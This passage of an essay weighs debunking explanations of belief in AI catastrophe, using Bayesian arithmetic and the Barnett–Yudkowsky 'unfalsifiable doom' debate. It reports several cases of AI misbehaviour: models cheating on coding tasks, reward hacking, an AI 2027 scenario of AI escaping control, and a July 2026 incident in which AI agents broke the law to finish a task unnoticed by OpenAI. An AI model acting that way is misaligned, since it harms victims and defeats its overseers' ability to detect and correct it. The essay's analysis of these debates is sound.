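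Selection often gives no such reason. White imagines a party whose host admits only people who already hold a certain belief. The host's policy explains why everyone inside agrees, but not how any guest came to hold the belief. If a student finds that her AI safety course attracted people who already agreed with her, she should stop treating their agreement as support, but she has learned nothing new about the arguments that convinced her before she applied.

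Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks what entitles someone to call an opponent biased. Ballantyne uses the term "dogmatic dismissal" for assuming that I am right and concluding that a clever, well-informed opponent must disagree because of bias. Ballantyne points out that this reasoning would let anyone ignore everyone who disagreed, including people who knew more. Someone can also infer bias when the evidence is so strong that only bias could explain resisting it, as with well-read members of the Flat Earth Society. Neither side has evidence that strong about extinction from AI.

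Ballantyne finds it more widely useful to identify something that tends to bias such judgements, show that it applies to the person judging, and check that nothing known about that person offsets it. In an example he borrows from the philosopher David Christensen, a father at a school music contest thinks his son played best. You can discount the father's opinion, but Ballantyne adds that this would change if the father were a professional judge who had trained himself out of favouritism. A critic who points to safety researchers' salaries has taken the first two steps, but still has to consider what might offset the bias, such as the researchers' practice at making forecasts that other people score. Ballantyne concludes that people will have good grounds for debunking their opponents less often than they would like.

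### What is a community's belief worth?

For an outsider who can't judge the arguments about AI, the safety community's belief in the danger is a form of testimony. Its value depends on how much more likely the community would be to believe in the danger if it were real than if it were not. If she initially thinks the danger is real with probability p, and the community would believe in it with probability a if it were real and b if it were not, her new estimate should be pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

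Suppose she starts by giving the claim a 5 per cent chance of being true. Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 50 would be true and 950 false. A community that believes true claims with probability 0.9 and false ones with probability 0.8 would accept 45 of the true claims and 760 of the false ones. Only 45 of the 805 claims it accepts are true, so its belief should raise her estimate to about 5.6 per cent. If it accepted false claims with probability 0.1, it would accept only 95 false claims, and its belief should raise her estimate to about 32 per cent.

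| Chance the community believes it if true | Chance the community believes it if false | Outsider's estimate, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 8.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 5.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5% |

A critic who shows that friendship or money would have produced the belief anyway moves the outsider down the table to a lower estimate. Even if the critic succeeds completely, her estimate only returns to 5 per cent. To lower it further, the critic would have to show that the community is more likely to believe in a danger when it is not real than when it is, which is much harder.

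The same reasoning applies in reverse to explanations of why people doubt the danger. Suppose the outsider hears that eminent computer scientists dismiss the danger, and assumes that they would dismiss it with probability 0.9 if it were unreal and 0.3 if it were real. Her estimate of the probability that the danger is real should fall from 5 to 1.7 per cent. If she then learns that the subject embarrassed them so much that they would have dismissed a real danger with probability 0.85, her estimate should rise back to 4.7 per cent.

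Newport used this kind of reasoning in a New York Times column in September 2026. According to Singal's *Will AI Kill You?*, Newport argued that some AI leaders' apocalyptic talk doesn't show that they have seen evidence the public hasn't, because rationalists always talk about AI that way. This is a fair point about testimony. If people would sound the alarm whether or not they had seen alarming results, their alarm is weak evidence of such results.

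Singal, a journalist who donates to effective altruist causes and admits that this may bias him, objects that believers' oddness is no reason to discount their claims. He also notes that Newport contrasted them with calmer figures such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang has more reason than almost anyone to oppose a panic about AI and would probably sound calm whether or not the danger was real, so his calm is also weak evidence against their claims.

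Reading the arguments gives the outsider evidence beyond the community's word. Suppose her estimate is 5.6 per cent when she reads Carlsmith's case, and she judges that she would be three times as likely to find an argument this good if the danger were real than if it were not. Her estimate should rise to about 15 per cent. Carlsmith worked for a funder of AI safety, but that doesn't change the factor of three if she can check each step herself. His employer matters more where she has to take his word, for example on how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power. The factor would also change if the community has spent 20 years keeping its most persuasive arguments and dropping the rest.

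A believer who has studied the arguments is in a different position from the outsider. As White observes, people don't normally treat their own belief in something as further evidence for it. A debunking explanation therefore doesn't discredit any testimony the believer was relying on, although it may suggest that she weighed the arguments badly. If so, she should weigh them again, preferably with someone who disagrees.

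### The charge that doom is unfalsifiable

The explanations that bypass evidence would be more plausible if believers held the same view whatever happened. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares of this in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three are the former Epoch AI researchers who founded Mechanize, the company that aims to automate work. They criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences very unlike ours and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want.

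Barnett and colleagues want the theory to predict something about today's weaker systems. They say it would be unreasonable to demand an existing murderous superintelligence as proof. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies train their systems to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that you could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence you have no reason to think so.

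Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily companies would make them behave well, and then said their theory had been compatible with both all along. They call the pair's method closer to theology than to science. The supporting material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists real misbehaviour, including a model that cheated on coding tasks and a chatbot that praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human failings and so count against the claim that AI has alien motives.

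Probability theory can help check part of this charge. If an event would raise your confidence in a theory, its absence has to lower it. Suppose someone gives the theory a 20 per cent chance, and thinks a serious incident in the next year is 60 per cent likely if the theory is right and 30 per cent likely if it is wrong. An incident should raise her estimate to 33 per cent, and a quiet year should lower it to 12.5 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat each friendly conversation as very weak evidence against their view, but if they count misbehaviour in its favour, they have to give good behaviour some weight against it.

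S.K. argues in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply, that no current AI system could survive without people, so none would gain anything by attacking them. The theory therefore also predicts that current systems will behave well. This defence is valid, but it concedes much of the complaint, because it means that the most important test will come only when an AI is strong enough to win. S.K. also offers evidence of alien motives, such as a version of ChatGPT that developed a persona obsessed with spirals. But nobody had predicted spirals, so this looks like fitting the theory to events, which is what Barnett and colleagues object to. S.K.'s remaining point is stronger: even if AI has human motives, that is not very reassuring, since humans have committed genocide.

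Other defenders say an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. A beginner who plays a top chess program can't predict its moves, but knows he will lose. But he knows this because the program has beaten stronger players under the same rules, and no one has a comparable record for superintelligence. People who can predict a distant outcome can usually also say something about the path. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can predict where it will appear in the sky next week.

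The optimists' theory is hard to test too. Barnett and colleagues argue that engineers will make AI safe as they did cars and planes, by releasing successive versions and fixing what goes wrong. Every small failure fits this account, since it gives engineers something to fix. They don't say how serious an incident would have to be to count against their view. If pessimists and optimists expect the same events until very late, earlier events can't be evidence for either view.

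Both sides therefore have reason to be less certain. According to Lawfare, the book's thesis depends on three open questions: how hard it is to make AI share human aims, whether a hostile AI would defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A claim that nobody can yet test may still be true, but near-certainty about it is hard to justify. The charge therefore weakens Yudkowsky's position, which puts the risk at almost 100 per cent, more than that of someone who puts it at 10 per cent.

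Some readers focused on financial motives. One conceded that the essay's arguments were reasonable but found them hard to trust, because Mechanize stands to profit from faster AI development. Another answered that Yudkowsky's institute pays him $600,000 a year and might lose its donors if he stopped warning of extinction. Neither financial interest has any bearing on whether training an AI resembles evolution, which is one of the main disagreements between the essay and the book. Barnett and colleagues say it doesn't, because natural selection can act only on genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network and so gives people finer control.

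The worried communities have not hidden the essay from newcomers. 80,000 Hours includes it among the critiques listed in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a page of sources for a video about the book.

### Dates that moved both ways

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are a better test, because measured progress can change them long before any catastrophe. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon escapes control. Kokotajlo's own median date for AGI was then 2028. By November 2025 he was saying "around 2030", because progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier, after estimating that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months.

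Internet of Bugs, in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, treats the later dates as proof that no evidence will ever affect these predictions. It says that forecasters who miss simply move the date and insist that they were right. That would be a good description of someone whose date always moves later. If her next revision is predictable, she should make it now. But unlike most postponed prophecies of apocalypse, the AI Futures dates moved later and then earlier, each time after new information about the speed of progress.

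The revisions concern only when powerful AI will arrive. Someone could adjust that date every month and never reconsider whether powerful AI would be a disaster. To test whether the belief in disaster responds to evidence, researchers would have to ask people, before and after important results about controlling AI, how dangerous AGI would be if it arrived in a given year. Hutchinson's account of longtermists worrying less about extinction suggests that some people's estimates do change, but she describes a general change of mood and gives no before-and-after estimates.

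### One attack, two readings

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave both sides the same new evidence. Singal reads it as a small example of what pessimists had long predicted. The agents broke the law to complete their assigned task, not out of malice, and OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport blames OpenAI. He says the company took a common technology that millions of programmers use with few problems, removed restrictions, added dangerous features and released it without proper safeguards. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest. He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this kind, but no catastrophe.

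Both readings fit the facts, because careless companies and single-minded agents can easily occur together. The attack did little to help anyone choose between them, since people who held either view in June would have thought such an incident fairly likely. It should have surprised people who thought of AI agents as tools that stay within their instructions. The attack is also consistent with the view of Barnett and colleagues, who had named reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, among the most plausible risks and expected people to learn from such failures.

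The two sides' predictions may differ from here. If fixing problems as they appear is enough, serious incidents per million hours of agent work should fall, even as agents become more capable. If the pessimists are right, fixes should work on familiar failures, but more capable agents should fail in new ways, and developers should increasingly learn about these new failures from the victims. Each side could make numerical predictions for 2027 now.

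Newport now calls for intervention against the leading companies, and says the last straw was Anthropic employees talking as if they were willing to risk billions of lives. But he still says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that, if one is possible at all, it is many technical innovations away.

A reader commented under Newport's essay that the best models scored no more than 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, early in 2026 and had completely solved it by September. Even a much smaller gain would be hard to reconcile with Newport's earlier view that progress was stalling. If he objects that no test score measures superintelligence, he should say what would, because otherwise his confidence is as hard to test as the confidence he criticises.

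One columnist can't show how doubters in general responded. New estimates from the 11 sceptics in the 2023 study would be better evidence.

### What critics would have to predict

Critics who explain worry about AI catastrophe by psychology should meet the standard they set for believers. If a critic attributes rising concern to hysteria and falling concern to changing fashion, no result could count against her explanation. For each explanation, the table gives a prediction that its supporters could publish in advance and a result that would count against the explanation.

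| Explanation | Prediction to publish in advance | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Very large numbers | Asked to assume that AI risk is a thousand times smaller, most people who rank it first will still rank it first | Most of them move it down |
| Thinking errors | Reading a vivid story of AI takeover will raise believers' estimates by a stated amount, and a list of the steps it requires will lower them again | Neither changes their estimates |
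| Money and status | Safety researchers who lose their funding by lottery will lower their estimates more than those who keep it | The two groups' estimates stay alike |
| Secular end-times belief | After results that both sides agreed beforehand would be reassuring, believers will keep their estimates and recruit harder | Their estimates fall |
| Group dynamics | When a respected figure changes his mind without giving new reasons, his followers will move within weeks and outsiders won't | Followers wait for the reasons, or outsiders move just as much |

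The same studies should include doubters. If they test whether safety researchers change their views after losing their funding, they should also test whether AI company engineers change theirs after losing their shares, and whether other doubters follow when a respected sceptic changes his mind. If both groups respond equally to money or to their leaders, the explanation applies to people in general and gives no reason to distrust one side more than the other.

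Critics also need to say which explanation they favour before they see the results. Suppose all five explanations are false, and each study has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to confirm its explanation by luck. A critic who waits for the results before choosing her explanation then has about a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one that appears to be confirmed.
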